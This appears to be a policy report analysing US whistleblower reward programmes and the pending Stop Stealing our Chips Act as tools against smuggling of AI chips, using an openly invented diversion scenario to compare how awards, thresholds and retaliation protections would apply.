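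Delay is the loudest complaint from whistleblowers' advocates. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, runs a campaign against "crippling delays" at the SEC. Grunewald warns that few insiders will risk a career for a reward that may take a decade. Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because the SEC must win the case, collect the money and sort out rival claims before it can pay. It could sort out claims faster with more staff, and the presumption of 30 percent for smaller awards leaves less to argue about.

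The legal scholar Alexander Platt argues in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) that a small number of well-connected law firms, some with former SEC officials on their staff, dominate the awards with little public oversight. He draws on records obtained under freedom of information law. Silver Law Group's partner on a $19.95 million award in 2026 was a former SEC prosecutor. These firms may win because they turn away weak clients and know what investigators need, which would save the agency work. They may also win because the SEC's staff read their letters first. Award figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The SEC would also have to show how it treats equally good tips from people without a well-known lawyer.

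Many people object to paying someone who took part in the wrongdoing. Dodd-Frank bars awards to anyone convicted of a crime connected with the case, and when the SEC calculates an award, it does not count money the whistleblower has to pay. People who played a smaller part can still receive an award, at a reduced rate. An agency that refused to pay any participants would lose some of its best witnesses. These rules offer little to the broker in the invented order, since he would probably face prosecution. They would do more for a warehouse worker who changed the labels and only later understood why.

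Grunewald points out that partners who staged a breach to claim the reward would lose money, since the penalty is larger than the award. An employee could profit by luring an employer into a breach and leaving it to pay the penalty, but he knows of no case where this happened. The British regulators also worried about entrapment, and about defence lawyers telling a court that a witness stood to gain from a conviction. The second worry is harder to dismiss, and it is one reason why documents matter more than testimony.

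### How far chip smuggling resembles securities fraud

The SEC mostly deals with companies and people whose money is within reach of an American court, while BIS often doesn't. Excluding the Cadence case, BIS's 52 administrative actions in fiscal 2025 brought in an average of about $250,000. No more than about a dozen can have exceeded $1 million, so an SEC-style threshold would have ruled out awards in at least three-quarters of BIS's administrative cases that year. Criminal fines could add to the pool if a chip programme counted them.

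Potential awards in large chip cases are enormous, but they depend on whether the company can pay its fine. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction. For the invented order, the maximum fine would be $400 million, and the whistleblower's share would be $40 million to $120 million. The front company almost certainly cannot pay that much. If the technician reports it, BIS may prove the whole case but collect no money to pay an award.

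The salesperson has better prospects, provided she can show that her employer ignored the red flags, because an American server maker has the money to pay a penalty. Grunewald and IAPS both make this point in defence of awards, and add that many foreign firms would pay to protect their business in the United States, with TSMC as their main example. Awards would therefore mostly bring in reports about careless or complicit suppliers, and fewer about smugglers. Those reports could still be very valuable, because smugglers can't get servers without a supplier. Awards would help little when a convincing front company has deceived a careful supplier.

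The research on deterrence also applies better to some companies than to others. Berger and Lee studied listed companies, which have shareholders, reputations and a future to protect. A server maker in California resembles them, but a company registered last month to buy one shipment does not, and its owner may expect to abandon it.

Evidence is also harder to gather in smuggling cases. A company that lies to investors usually has to do so in its published accounts, and the SEC can demand the internal records that contradict them. In a smuggling case, the American seller's files may show nothing wrong, because the customer lied to the seller. A freight company in Hong Kong may hold the proof that the servers left Malaysia, and an AI developer in China may hold the proof of who uses them. People in more than 130 countries have sent tips to the SEC, according to IAPS, so distance does not stop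 insiders from reporting, but it makes their reports harder to confirm. An American agency also cannot fund an award with money that a court in Singapore has seized under Singapore's own law.

Delay also matters more for chip diversion than for securities fraud. The SEC can act on a fraud five years late and still recover money for investors, to whom it returned about $731 million in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026). A fine imposed five years after a diversion doesn't bring back the chips, which are out of date by then. The most useful response to the technician's tip might be to call Malaysian customs before the lorry leaves, or to add the front company to the Entity List. Neither produces a penalty, so neither would earn him an award under the SEC's rules. BIS could fill that gap with modest fixed payments to informers, which its budget already allows.

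## US rewards for reporting sanctions breaches and money laundering

BIS has no award programme, but the Treasury has had one since 2021 that can sometimes reward a tip about smuggled chips. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering rules, runs it under 31 U.S.C. 5323. As at the SEC, a whistleblower can get 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects. A tip about an export offence qualifies only if it also leads to a case under one of four other laws. In spring 2026 FinCEN was still writing the rules for paying awards.

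### What the programme covers

Congress created the present programme on 1 January 2021. At first it covered only breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks and other financial firms to keep records, run anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious transactions. The Treasury could pay up to 30 percent, but the law set no minimum, and any payment depended on Congress providing the money.

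In December 2022 Congress set the minimum award at 10 percent and created a fund, financed by penalties, to pay the awards. It also extended the programme to cover violations of three sanctions laws. The most important is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal basis for most US sanctions. FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), the proposed rule for the programme, lists the other two as the Trading With the Enemy Act and a law on foreign drug traffickers.

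ECRA is not one of the four laws. From 2001 until Congress passed ECRA in 2018, the export rules were based mainly on IEEPA, so under that arrangement a tip about smuggled chips would probably have qualified directly. Today a sale to a company on BIS's Entity List breaks export law, but it breaks sanctions law only if the Treasury has separately sanctioned the buyer or the destination.

The federal crime of money laundering, which a smuggler commits by laundering his profits, is not covered either, because it is in the general criminal code and not the Bank Secrecy Act. Under that Act, a bank can be liable for failing to watch for laundered money.

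Some tips about Chinese AI companies could qualify for an award without an export case. The Treasury uses IEEPA to restrict American investment in AI and semiconductors in China, so an employee of an American fund could claim an award for reporting that the fund had hidden such an investment. Congress gave those restrictions a new legal basis in December 2025, and the Treasury has not yet replaced the old regulations, so eligibility for these awards may change.

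### How a tip about AI chips can qualify

The whistleblower must give FinCEN original information before any authority asks her about the subject. She may first tell another Treasury office, the Justice Department or her employer, but must then send FinCEN the same information within a "reasonable time". BIS is not on that list, so a tip to BIS alone does not start a claim.

She could even lose the award by telling BIS first. Under the proposed rule, information is no longer voluntary if an agency has already made an informal inquiry about the matter. If a BIS agent phones her with questions before she has written to FinCEN, a strict reading of the rule could make her report too late to qualify. The National Whistleblower Center has also criticised the definition, fearing that FinCEN could turn away people who first went to a third party or an internal channel, according to National Law Review's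 *FinCEN’s Proposed Rule* (2026). Until FinCEN settles the point, filing with both agencies on the same day is safer.

The Treasury or the Justice Department must then win more than $1 million in fines, penalties, settlement payments or similar sums in a case under one of the four laws. Forfeited property, frozen assets and compensation for victims do not count. The total includes sums from every claim in the case, even claims under other laws. FinCEN gives the example of a prosecution that combines a Bank Secrecy Act charge with bank fraud. By the same logic, if a court fined a server maker for sanctions and export offences in one case, the whistleblower could claim a share of the whole fine.

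Once there is such a case, the whistleblower can also claim a share of penalties that other agencies impose based on the same information. Axelrod described this route to whistleblowers in his 2023 memorandum at BIS. *A New Era of Export Control and Sanctions Enforcement* points out that the 2022 law does not spell it out. However, FinCEN now supports Axelrod's reading, and a footnote in its proposal names BIS as an agency whose penalties might count.

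A whistleblower must apply for her reward within 90 days after the Treasury posts a notice of the case on its website, or within 180 days for another agency's penalty. Nobody has to tell her when the notice is posted.

Suppose the bank in the invented order is American, and its managers told the compliance officer to let the $200 million payment through and file no report. She tells FinCEN, which fines the bank $20 million under the Bank Secrecy Act. Her information also leads BIS to the server maker, which had accepted money from a company that did not appear in the order. BIS fines the server maker $100 million. If both companies pay in full, she can expect between $12 million and $36 million.

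The data-centre technician sends FinCEN and BIS photographs of the serial numbers and of the lorry that took the servers away. The photographs are better evidence of diversion than anything the bank has. BIS fines the server maker the same $100 million, but nobody brings a case under the four laws, so the technician gets nothing. He would also get nothing if prosecutors convicted the broker of export offences and money laundering.

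The threshold could also rule out an award for the compliance officer. If FinCEN fined the bank $900,000 instead of $20 million, and no other Treasury or Justice case brought the total over the threshold, she would get nothing from the fine and no share of BIS's $100 million.

In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for shipments to Huawei. An insider could not have claimed a reward, because BIS brought the case under the export rules alone. For a sanctions penalty of the same size, the reward would have been at least $30 million. The charges announced in the March 2026 server case also appear to fall outside the four laws.

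A whistleblower's lawyer therefore has good reason to look for a negligent bank or a sanctioned buyer. That search may produce useful evidence about who paid for the chips, which BIS often lacks. But it does little for people who see only the hardware, even though they are often the ones who can show that the chips were moved.

### Who can claim, and when

People of any nationality can claim a reward, wherever they live. Axelrod's memorandum emphasized this, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, presumably because so much diversion happens abroad. Companies cannot claim, so a distributor that reports a rival gets nothing, though one of its employees might be able to claim a reward. The proposed rule also excludes certain foreign officials, since payments to them could look like interference in another country's affairs.

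A whistleblower doesn't need to have seen the breach. A freight agent could report what a colleague told him, or an original analysis that combines public records. He could file the tip anonymously without a lawyer, whereas the SEC requires anonymous whistleblowers to have one if they want an award. He would need a lawyer only if he wanted to stay anonymous when he applied for the award.

FinCEN would treat people who took part in the scheme much as the SEC does, and it offers them no immunity from prosecution. A warehouse worker who changed labels because he was told to would want legal advice before describing what he did under his own name.

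FinCEN plans to presume that a whistleblower gets the full 30 percent when the award would be $15 million or less. The SEC has a similar presumption, but its limit is $5 million.

The proposed waiting period for directors, auditors and compliance staff is poorly suited to chip smuggling. They would have to wait 120 days after obtaining the information before giving it to FinCEN, so that their company could investigate and perhaps report itself. In the invented order, the lorry took the servers away within two weeks of the inspection. The compliance officer could alert BIS at once, but she might lose the award if BIS then questioned her.

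FinCEN's draft lacks the SEC's exception for serious harm or obstruction, although FinCEN asked the public whether it should add one for threats to national security. A national security exception would cover many chip cases, and there is a strong argument for it because a late tip cannot stop the shipment, even if it earns an award.

A company can also use the 120 days to reduce the penalty. The Justice Department's National Security Division generally neither prosecutes nor fines a company that promptly discloses its own export or sanctions crimes, cooperates and fixes the problems, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), also reduces its penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Such disclosures may help enforcement, but they could leave no penalty from which to pay the compliance officer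 a reward.

### What protects the person who reports

The statute protects employees who report possible breaches of the four laws to the Treasury, the Justice Department or their employer. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Department and, in some circumstances, sue in federal court. She keeps this protection even if she does not qualify for an award, and her employer cannot make her sign it away or force her into private arbitration. But the protection does not cover staff of insured banks, so the compliance officer could win an award under this statute but would need another law to protect her from retaliation.

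FinCEN's proposed rule would forbid anyone to stop a person from contacting the Treasury or the Justice Department about these laws. It would leave open whether a confidentiality agreement could stop that person from contacting anyone else, including BIS, so an employer could comply with the rule and still leave its staff afraid to call the export hotline.

FinCEN must keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, but it may share that identity with other agencies or foreign police if it decides this is necessary to enforce the four laws. Prosecutors may also have to reveal it to a defendant. A technician in Southeast Asia may worry more about his own country's police than about his employer, and he could not veto a decision by FinCEN to tell them who he is.

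### Other American rewards

The Justice Department's Criminal Division began its own trial programme in August 2024 and widened it in May 2025. It pays for information about corporate crime in listed areas, including sanctions offences, money laundering involving financial institutions, foreign bribery, and trade, tariff and customs fraud. Export-control offences are not on the list. A lawyer might argue that declaring servers as "adapters" is customs fraud, but the wording seems aimed at importers who dodge duties, and the department decides whether to pay.

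The award comes only from property that the defendant forfeits, such as cash or goods connected with the crime. If the forfeiture exceeds $1 million, the department may pay up to 30 percent of the first $100 million in net proceeds and up to 5 percent of the next $400 million. FinCEN instead excludes forfeited property and counts fines and penalties, so the same case could produce a large award from one programme and nothing from the other.

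Forfeiture would suit smuggling cases better than fines do, because a front company may have no money for a penalty, but the servers are valuable if agents can seize them. If the salesperson's tip led to the seizure of all 500 servers in California, and the department sold them for their full value of about $200 million and deducted nothing, she could receive up to $35 million. In practice there would be costs to deduct, and the law would restrict who could buy the servers. The larger obstacle is that an export offence alone would not qualify, so the case would also have to involve a sanctioned buyer or some other listed crime.

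The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme, which dates from 1984, pays for information on terrorism and some other threats to national security, and does not depend on fines or forfeitures. By its own account, it has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people. It has offered up to $15 million for information that disrupts the finances of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Some of these offers concerned people accused of buying American electronics for Iranian drones. It has also offered rewards for information about North Korea's evasion of sanctions.

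Its best-known payments went to people who helped find terrorists, and no payment for exposing a procurement network seems to be public. The department may have good reasons for secrecy, since an informant might still live near the people he exposed, but a freight agent in Hong Kong cannot tell whether anyone in his position has ever been paid. The offers probably don't cover a shipment of AI chips to an ordinary Chinese company. They might cover one bound for the Revolutionary Guards, and the informant could then receive a reward even if nobody ever paid a fine.

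### Five years of tips without final rules

FinCEN has taken tips since May 2021, at first mostly by email. Staff in its Office of the Whistleblower read each tip and decide whether to pass it to FinCEN's enforcement office, OFAC or the Justice Department, which decide what to do with it. FinCEN opened a dedicated website for tips in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *What's that Sound?* (2026), a legal commentary published that April.

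The proposed rule appeared on 1 April 2026, more than five years after Congress created the programme, as Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026) points out. FinCEN took comments until 1 June. In late April, National Law Review reported that FinCEN was acting on tips but that the process for paying awards still depended on final rules. People who had already applied for awards had presumably received nothing. Under the proposal, they would have to apply again on a new form.

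FinCEN received an average of 87 new tips a year from 2021 to 2024, or about 350 in all. The annual number grew more than sixfold in the second year and nearly doubled in the third. About 3 percent of tips led to an award application, which suggests roughly ten applications. FinCEN does not say how many tips concerned AI chips or led to a penalty.

These numbers are far smaller than those of the SEC's whistleblower programme, which received about 3,000 tips in its first full year. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the missing rules, because the SEC was already well known to investors and FinCEN's programme only began covering sanctions breaches at the end of 2022. About a fifth of FinCEN's early tips had also gone to other federal award programmes, so some of these people might have come forward anyway. Still, FinCEN expects tips to at least double soon after a final rule takes effect.

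The tips that did arrive show that a law can attract information before an agency is ready to pay for it. Investigators benefit, at least for a while, because they can use the information now and settle the claims later. The whistleblower carries the risk, since she may lose her job within weeks of reporting, before the agency has decided which form she should have used or whether she gave her information voluntarily. If early applicants wait for years, their lawyers will tell later applicants, and the agency may find it hard to regain their trust.

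A lack of money to run the programme is unlikely to explain most of the delay. FinCEN expects the new system to cost about $1.8 million in its first year and $1.6 million a year after that, less than 1 percent of its 2023 budget. The estimate covers technology, public outreach and some staff time, so it does not show how many people review tips. FinCEN had other large rules to write under the same 2021 legislation, and these probably took priority. The SEC, by contrast, had a legal deadline and adopted its rules about ten months after Dodd-Frank passed.

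The Financial Integrity Fund, which pays the awards, could later run short of money. It generally receives penalties from cases under the four laws, but not BIS's penalties. In the compliance officer's case, the fund would receive at most $20 million from the bank and might owe her $36 million. FinCEN says that cases under the four laws should finance both kinds of award. That may work over many cases, but if the fund ran short, the officer would have to wait until other companies had paid their fines.

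Some penalty money from sanctions cases goes to a federal fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism, and FinCEN would exclude that money when it calculated an award. A person who reports chips going to Iran could therefore receive a share of only part of the fine.

FinCEN has kept asking for tips in the meantime. In September 2026 it issued a bulletin seeking information on Iranian sanctions evasion and offering possible awards, according to Newsroom America. It could issue a similar bulletin asking for tips about the banks and payment firms that chip smugglers use. That bulletin would need to explain that a tip about chips can qualify for an award only if it also involves one of the four laws. Otherwise, people might take risks for an award they could not get.

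The Justice Department has shown that a simpler reward scheme can start much sooner. On 1 October 2026 the head of its fraud division told staff to design incentives for whistleblowers, and 19 days later the department announced payments of $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges (Justice Department, 2026). A whistleblower does not have to wait for a conviction or for the government to collect a fine, and can still seek a larger award elsewhere. The department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) limits the payments to health-care fraud and fraud on certain government programmes, so tips about smuggled chips do not qualify.

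The speed is partly due to the new programme's smaller scale. A department can set fixed payments far more easily than FinCEN can write rules for sharing penalties among rival claimants, who can appeal to the courts. The new programme has no record yet of paying people on time. But a fixed payment would help the technician, because his evidence might lead to charges against a smuggler with no money to pay a penalty. A payment of $30,000 would not replace a lost career, but it might cover his rent while he looked for another job.

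## The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill in Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to create an award programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security. A whistleblower could then claim an award for a tip about smuggled chips even if the case involved no bank, sanctioned buyer or health-care fraud. The bill would also let people who report export breaches sue employers who punish them for it. It covers all controlled goods, not only chips. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026, but it has not become law.

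### Two versions in Congress

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025. Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson introduced a House version that November. Its cosponsors include the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, according to the Office of Congressman Kean (2025). On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 1, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The Senate passed its own version four weeks later by unanimous consent, which means that no senator objected and no vote was recorded, according to Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

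Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it. As of June 2026, the full House had not voted on Kean's bill, according to Congress Docket's bill tracker, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. That month Kean proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Congress passes that bill nearly every year, so members attach many smaller measures to it. The House passed its defence bill in July, according to House Republicans (2026).

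By November, the public argument was about other measures. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) names three chip bills in the Senate's version of the defence bill, but the whistleblower bill is not among them. Congress hopes to finish the defence bill by the end of 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. If the whistleblower bill has not become law when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. The House could still pass the Senate's text as a standalone bill before then.

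The Senate relaxed BIS's deadlines before passing the bill. The version Rounds introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), required BIS to finish most investigations within 180 days and update whistleblowers every 30 days. The text that passed, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, allows a "reasonable amount of time" for investigations and 90 days between updates. Some press reports, such as *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, still gave the 30-day figure after the vote. Kean's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, is stricter about paying awards but looser about updates.

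| Provision | Senate, as introduced | Senate, as passed | House, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First update, then later ones | 30 days, then every 30 | 90 days, then every 90 | 60 days, then every 180 |
| Time limit for investigations | 180 days unless complex | "Reasonable" time | "Reasonable" time |
| Must BIS pay an award? | No, it "may" | No, it "may" | Yes, it "shall" |
| Smallest fine that counts | None | None | More than $1 million |
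| Sworn statement needed for an award | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on stopping staff from contacting the Commerce Department | No | No | Yes |

All three versions set awards at 10 to 30 percent of the fine the government collects. Kean's June amendment would give BIS 180 days to set up the programme, instead of the 120 days in the other versions.

### What a whistleblower would have to do

Under the Senate text, individuals of any nationality can claim an award, but companies cannot. The text excludes federal employees doing their jobs and people on the Treasury's main sanctions list, the Entity List or BIS's list of people barred from exporting. Working for a listed company does not put someone on the list, so a technician at Megaspeed could still claim an award.

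The salesperson would have to offer information from her own knowledge or analysis before any official asked for it. The information must also be new to the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees BIS, so she could lose the award if she tells someone else first. For example, if she goes to the FBI and it passes her documents to BIS a day before she does, BIS already knows the facts from another source. The House version makes an exception when the whistleblower was the original source, but the Senate text does not.

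For the same reason, IAPS goes too far when it suggests that whoever discovered TSMC's sales to Huawei could have earned $300 million. A laboratory discovered the sales, but companies cannot claim rewards, and the government learned of the sales from TSMC. To earn a reward, an engineer at the laboratory would have had to write to BIS before TSMC told the government.

BIS would have to run a secure website for reports. People could report anonymously, with or without a lawyer, though BIS could require their names before paying them. An award requires a statement made under penalty of perjury, and the Senate text includes no procedure for an anonymous person to swear to one. BIS could copy the SEC, where an anonymous whistleblower signs a declaration and their lawyer keeps it. Without clear instructions on the website, a technician might send photographs in a hurry and learn later that his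 unsworn tip did not qualify for an award.

BIS would then have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. BIS could leave out of its updates anything that might compromise its work, including whether an investigation exists. In a sensitive case, the technician might receive four messages a year confirming only that BIS had his report, which would still be more than he gets now.

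Sixty days is a short deadline for an agency but too long to stop a shipment like the one in the invented order. The Senate text covers goods that are "about to be exported", and BIS could act on a tip about them the same day, but the bill sets no shorter deadline for urgent tips.

### What an award could be worth

The size of an award depends first on the size of the fine. For each breach, ECRA lets BIS impose a civil fine of $300,000, adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large chip sale, twice the transaction value is the greater amount. A court can impose a criminal fine of up to $1 million for each wilful breach and send individuals to prison for up to 20 years. A general sentencing law also allows criminal fines of up to twice what the offender gained or the victims lost.

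Suppose a front company buys servers for $150 million and sends them to China. The maximum civil fine is $300 million.

| Outcome | BIS collects | Total awards at 10 to 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier ignored red flags and pays the maximum | $300 million | $30 million to $90 million |
| The supplier pays half the maximum | $150 million | $15 million to $45 million |
| BIS fines the front company $300 million but finds only $2 million | $2 million | $200,000 to $600,000 |
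| The front company has no money left | Nothing | Nothing |
| BIS puts the front company on the Entity List without a fine | Nothing | Nothing |

The same evidence about the servers could therefore earn a whistleblower $90 million or nothing, depending on who had broken the law and whether they could pay. A fine of $300 million is high, but Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay that much, in quarterly instalments over five years. Because awards are a share of what BIS has collected, a Seagate whistleblower might have had to wait five years for the full amount.

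A person deciding whether to report would also have to consider the chance of getting nothing. In fiscal 2025, the SEC granted roughly one award for every 310 tips it received, excluding those from its two most prolific senders. At those odds, a $30 million award has an expected value of about $96,000, probably less than the salesperson earns in a year or two. The comparison is rough, because people who won awards in 2025 had sent their tips years earlier. Someone with a signed end-user statement also has far better odds than the average sender.

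The Senate text requires people who report jointly to share an award equally. This may discourage cooperation between insiders who each know only part of what happened. The salesperson, who has the whole customer file, would give up half her award by reporting jointly with a freight agent who has one odd invoice. If all six insiders in the invented order reported together and the front company could pay only $2 million, each would receive at most $100,000. Under the House version, BIS could divide the money according to what each person contributed.

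The House version's $1 million threshold would exclude most of BIS's ordinary civil cases, but it might matter less for chips than it appears. The threshold applies to the fine BIS imposes, while the award is a percentage of what BIS collects. A case against a front company fined $300 million would meet the threshold even if the company paid only $2 million.

Congress may also raise the fines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved two other bills on the day it approved Kean's. One would increase civil penalties under ECRA, and the other would give the government ten years to bring a case. Larger fines would increase the awards for reporting a wealthy supplier, but not for reporting a company that has no money to pay the fine.

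### Compliance staff and accomplices

The Senate text bars awards for information that someone learned while handling compliance or internal audits for the company that broke the rules. The bar ends 120 days after the person reports the information to a supervisor or a senior compliance or legal officer. It does not apply if the person reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation, or that reporting is necessary to prevent "significant financial harm".

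Under these rules, the compliance officer at the bank in the invented order could report the server maker's breach at once, because she does not do compliance work for the server maker. The server maker's own compliance officer would have to wait, although he could probably stop the shipment sooner. If he knew that managers had staged dummy servers for an audit, as prosecutors allege in the March 2026 case, he could rely on the exception for obstruction. If he had only a suspicion, he might have to choose between reporting promptly and receiving an award.

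The exception for financial harm comes from securities law, where investors lose money. Chip smuggling mainly threatens national security, and the seller often makes a profit. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), Johnson proposes a similar State Department programme for arms exports, but with an exception that depends on "significant harm to national security". Using the same words in the chip bill would remove most of the problem.

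While the compliance officer waits, his company may report itself to BIS to earn a lower penalty, and his information would then no longer be new. The Senate text lacks the SEC's rule that treats a tip as submitted on the date of the internal report, so the officer could lose his award by following the procedure. The House version's exception for the original source would probably protect him.

Neither version expressly excludes people who took part in the smuggling. Both bar awards for information that someone obtained by committing a crime, which may or may not cover what the broker learned by setting up the front company. Under the Senate text, BIS could decline to pay him. Under the House version, BIS "shall" pay anyone who qualifies, and the factors for setting the amount do not include the person's own guilt. Kean's June amendment would let BIS consider other factors, but the minimum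 award would still be 10 percent. Dodd-Frank avoids this problem by barring awards to convicted participants.

The exceptions for compliance staff also apply to the bar on criminally obtained information. IAPS thinks this may be too broad. Read literally, the Act would let an employee who broke into a colleague's email claim an award, as long as he told his supervisor what he had found and then waited 120 days.

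### Decisions and money the bill leaves uncertain

A whistleblower could meet every condition in the Senate text and still receive nothing, because the bill says the Secretary "may" pay an award, not that he must. The 10 percent minimum applies only if he decides to pay. The bill has no appeals clause. A whistleblower who was denied an award could try to sue under the general law on agency decisions, but a court might find that Congress had left the choice to the Secretary. The current Secretary is Howard Lutnick, whom enforcement officials have accused of obstructing chip investigations, which he denies. An insider with evidence against a large American company may not want her award to depend on his decision. The House version uses "shall", which would give her a much stronger claim, though it has no appeals clause either.

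It is also unclear whether a tip that leads only to a seizure would earn an award. The Senate text describes the programme as rewarding information that leads to fines or to forfeitures, in which the government permanently takes the property. But the clause on awards and the formula for the amount mention only fines. If the salesperson's tip led agents to seize all 500 servers before they left California, she might get nothing unless BIS also fined someone for the attempt. The House version has a similar flaw. It counts a forfeiture only if the proceeds go into the award fund, which can receive only fines.

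Awards could be harder to fund when BIS's investigations end in criminal cases, as they often do. A criminal fine under ECRA appears to qualify for an award, because the Senate text refers to any fine under that law. But the Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would pay the awards, would receive only fines that the Secretary collects in cases he brings himself, and the Justice Department brings the criminal cases. If prosecutors won a $100 million fine from a server maker and BIS added none of its own, the whistleblower might qualify for up to $30 million from a fund that had received nothing from the case.

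Two clauses in the Senate text leave unclear whether the criminal fine goes to the new fund or to the Crime Victims Fund, which receives most federal criminal fines. One excludes from the new fund any money due to the Crime Victims Fund, and the other amends the law on the Crime Victims Fund to exclude any money due to the new fund. The House version would allow but not require BIS to pay awards for cases that other agencies bring using the same information.

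The fund should work well for BIS's own civil cases. It would receive the whole fine and owe at most 30 percent of it in awards, so it could not run short as FinCEN's might. The rest could pay for reviewing tips, training and the website. Once BIS had paid all outstanding awards, it could spend what was left on general enforcement. The Senate text sends any remainder to the Treasury at the end of each year, except the amount BIS is estimated to need for outstanding awards. The House version would keep at least $100 million in the fund.

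The fund would start empty. IAPS expects it to build up within a year or two, because the median annual total of export penalties since 2011 is $29 million. But under both versions, the fund receives only fines from cases that began with or depended on a whistleblower's information, so the first deposit can't arrive until BIS has investigated such a case, won it and collected the money. Until then, the Senate text requires BIS to pay for the programme from its existing budget, which also pays for its agents.

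### Protection at work

An employee who lost her job for reporting could sue directly in federal court. If she won, she would get the job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. Someone who earned $150,000 a year and won after two years without work would receive $600,000 plus interest. The anti-money-laundering law excludes staff of insured banks, but the Senate text does not, so the bank's compliance officer could sue too. These protections would largely close the gap in ECRA for people who work in the United States and report to BIS.

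The Senate text might not protect people who report only to their employer. Its ban on retaliation mentions internal reports, but it protects a "whistleblower", which the text defines as someone who has given information to the Secretary. Dodd-Frank has a similar ban and definition, and in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank did not protect an employee who had complained only inside his company. If a court followed that decision, a salesperson fired after raising doubts only with her manager would have no claim under the Senate text. The House version expressly covers employees in her position.

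The Senate text also has no clause on arbitration. Many American employees sign contracts that send disputes with their employer to a private arbitrator, and courts usually enforce those contracts unless Congress has ruled them out, as it did in the anti-money-laundering law. Without a similar clause, the right to sue in federal court may be of little use to a salesperson who has signed such a contract.

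Confidentiality agreements can also discourage employees from reporting. The House version forbids employers to "impede" anyone from contacting the Commerce Department about a possible export breach, but the Senate version does not. Under the House version, only people who suffer "discharge or other discrimination" can sue, so an employee who stayed silent for fear of breaking her contract could not. BIS might be able to fine the employer, since the ban would be part of ECRA, but the bill does not provide for this.

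The Senate text forbids Commerce Department staff from revealing anything that could identify a whistleblower, and exempts that information from public records requests. Other agencies, foreign police and defendants might still learn it, as under FinCEN's rules.

### People who report from abroad

The technician in Southeast Asia could claim an award, but the ban on retaliation probably would not protect him. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The leading whistleblower case on this presumption is *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 2014.

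Liu lived in Taiwan and worked as a compliance officer for the Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, the German engineering company. He said the company dismissed him because he objected to suspected bribes in sales of medical equipment to China and North Korea. He sued under Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation. The court rejected his claim because the employer, the employee and all the important events were foreign. It did not think Siemens's share listing in New York was enough for the ban to apply.

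Liu also pointed out that the SEC pays awards to people abroad. The court replied that paying a foreigner for information intrudes far less on another country than regulating how a foreign company treats its staff there. The same distinction fits the Senate text, which expressly includes people who are not US citizens. A non-citizen can work in California, so including them does not show that Congress wanted to control dismissals in Malaysia.

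A lawyer for the technician could argue, as Liu could not, that because ECRA's licence rules plainly apply to resales abroad, Congress could hardly have expected every witness to live in the United States. A court might accept this, but it could also decide that the licence rules apply abroad and the employment clause does not. The technician would therefore be unwise to give up his job relying on this argument.

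Congress could settle the question by adding a short clause like the one that extends employment discrimination law to US citizens working abroad for American-controlled companies. Such a clause would protect an American manager in Singapore, but it would protect the technician only if it also covered foreign citizens. Even then, an American judgment might be hard to enforce against a local employer with no business in the United States.

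Whistleblowers abroad may face more danger from local law than from dismissal, especially in China. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids people and organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Chinese criminal law also punishes people who unlawfully supply state secrets or intelligence to foreign organisations. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison, and serious cases can bring life imprisonment. An engineer who told BIS where a Chinese AI developer kept its smuggled servers would have to assume that prosecutors might treat the information as a state secret or as intelligence. Hong Kong's national security ordinance of 2024 also defines state secrets broadly, so a freight agent who reports shipments booked there may face a similar risk.

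In the transit countries, the risk depends more on the person's job. Singapore's Banking Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, for bank staff to disclose customer information outside certain exceptions. Malaysia's 2010 whistleblower law protects people who report to Malaysian enforcement agencies, not to BIS. The technician would therefore be safer reporting to the Malaysian authorities, but if they passed his information to BIS before he did, he might lose his award under the Senate text.

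An award could itself expose him, because a payment of several hundred thousand dollars from the US government is hard to explain to a bank, a tax office or a neighbour. The bill would let him report through a lawyer, who might arrange to receive the money, but BIS could not protect him from his own country's laws. For someone inside China, even a $90 million award might not be worth the risk unless he planned to leave.

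### Whether BIS could meet the deadlines

Assessing the tips on time looks feasible. If BIS received 2,000 tips a year and each took four hours to assess, it would need 8,000 hours a year, or four to five full-time staff. BIS would have to find these staff before the fund had any money, but it has asked Congress for far more staff than that.

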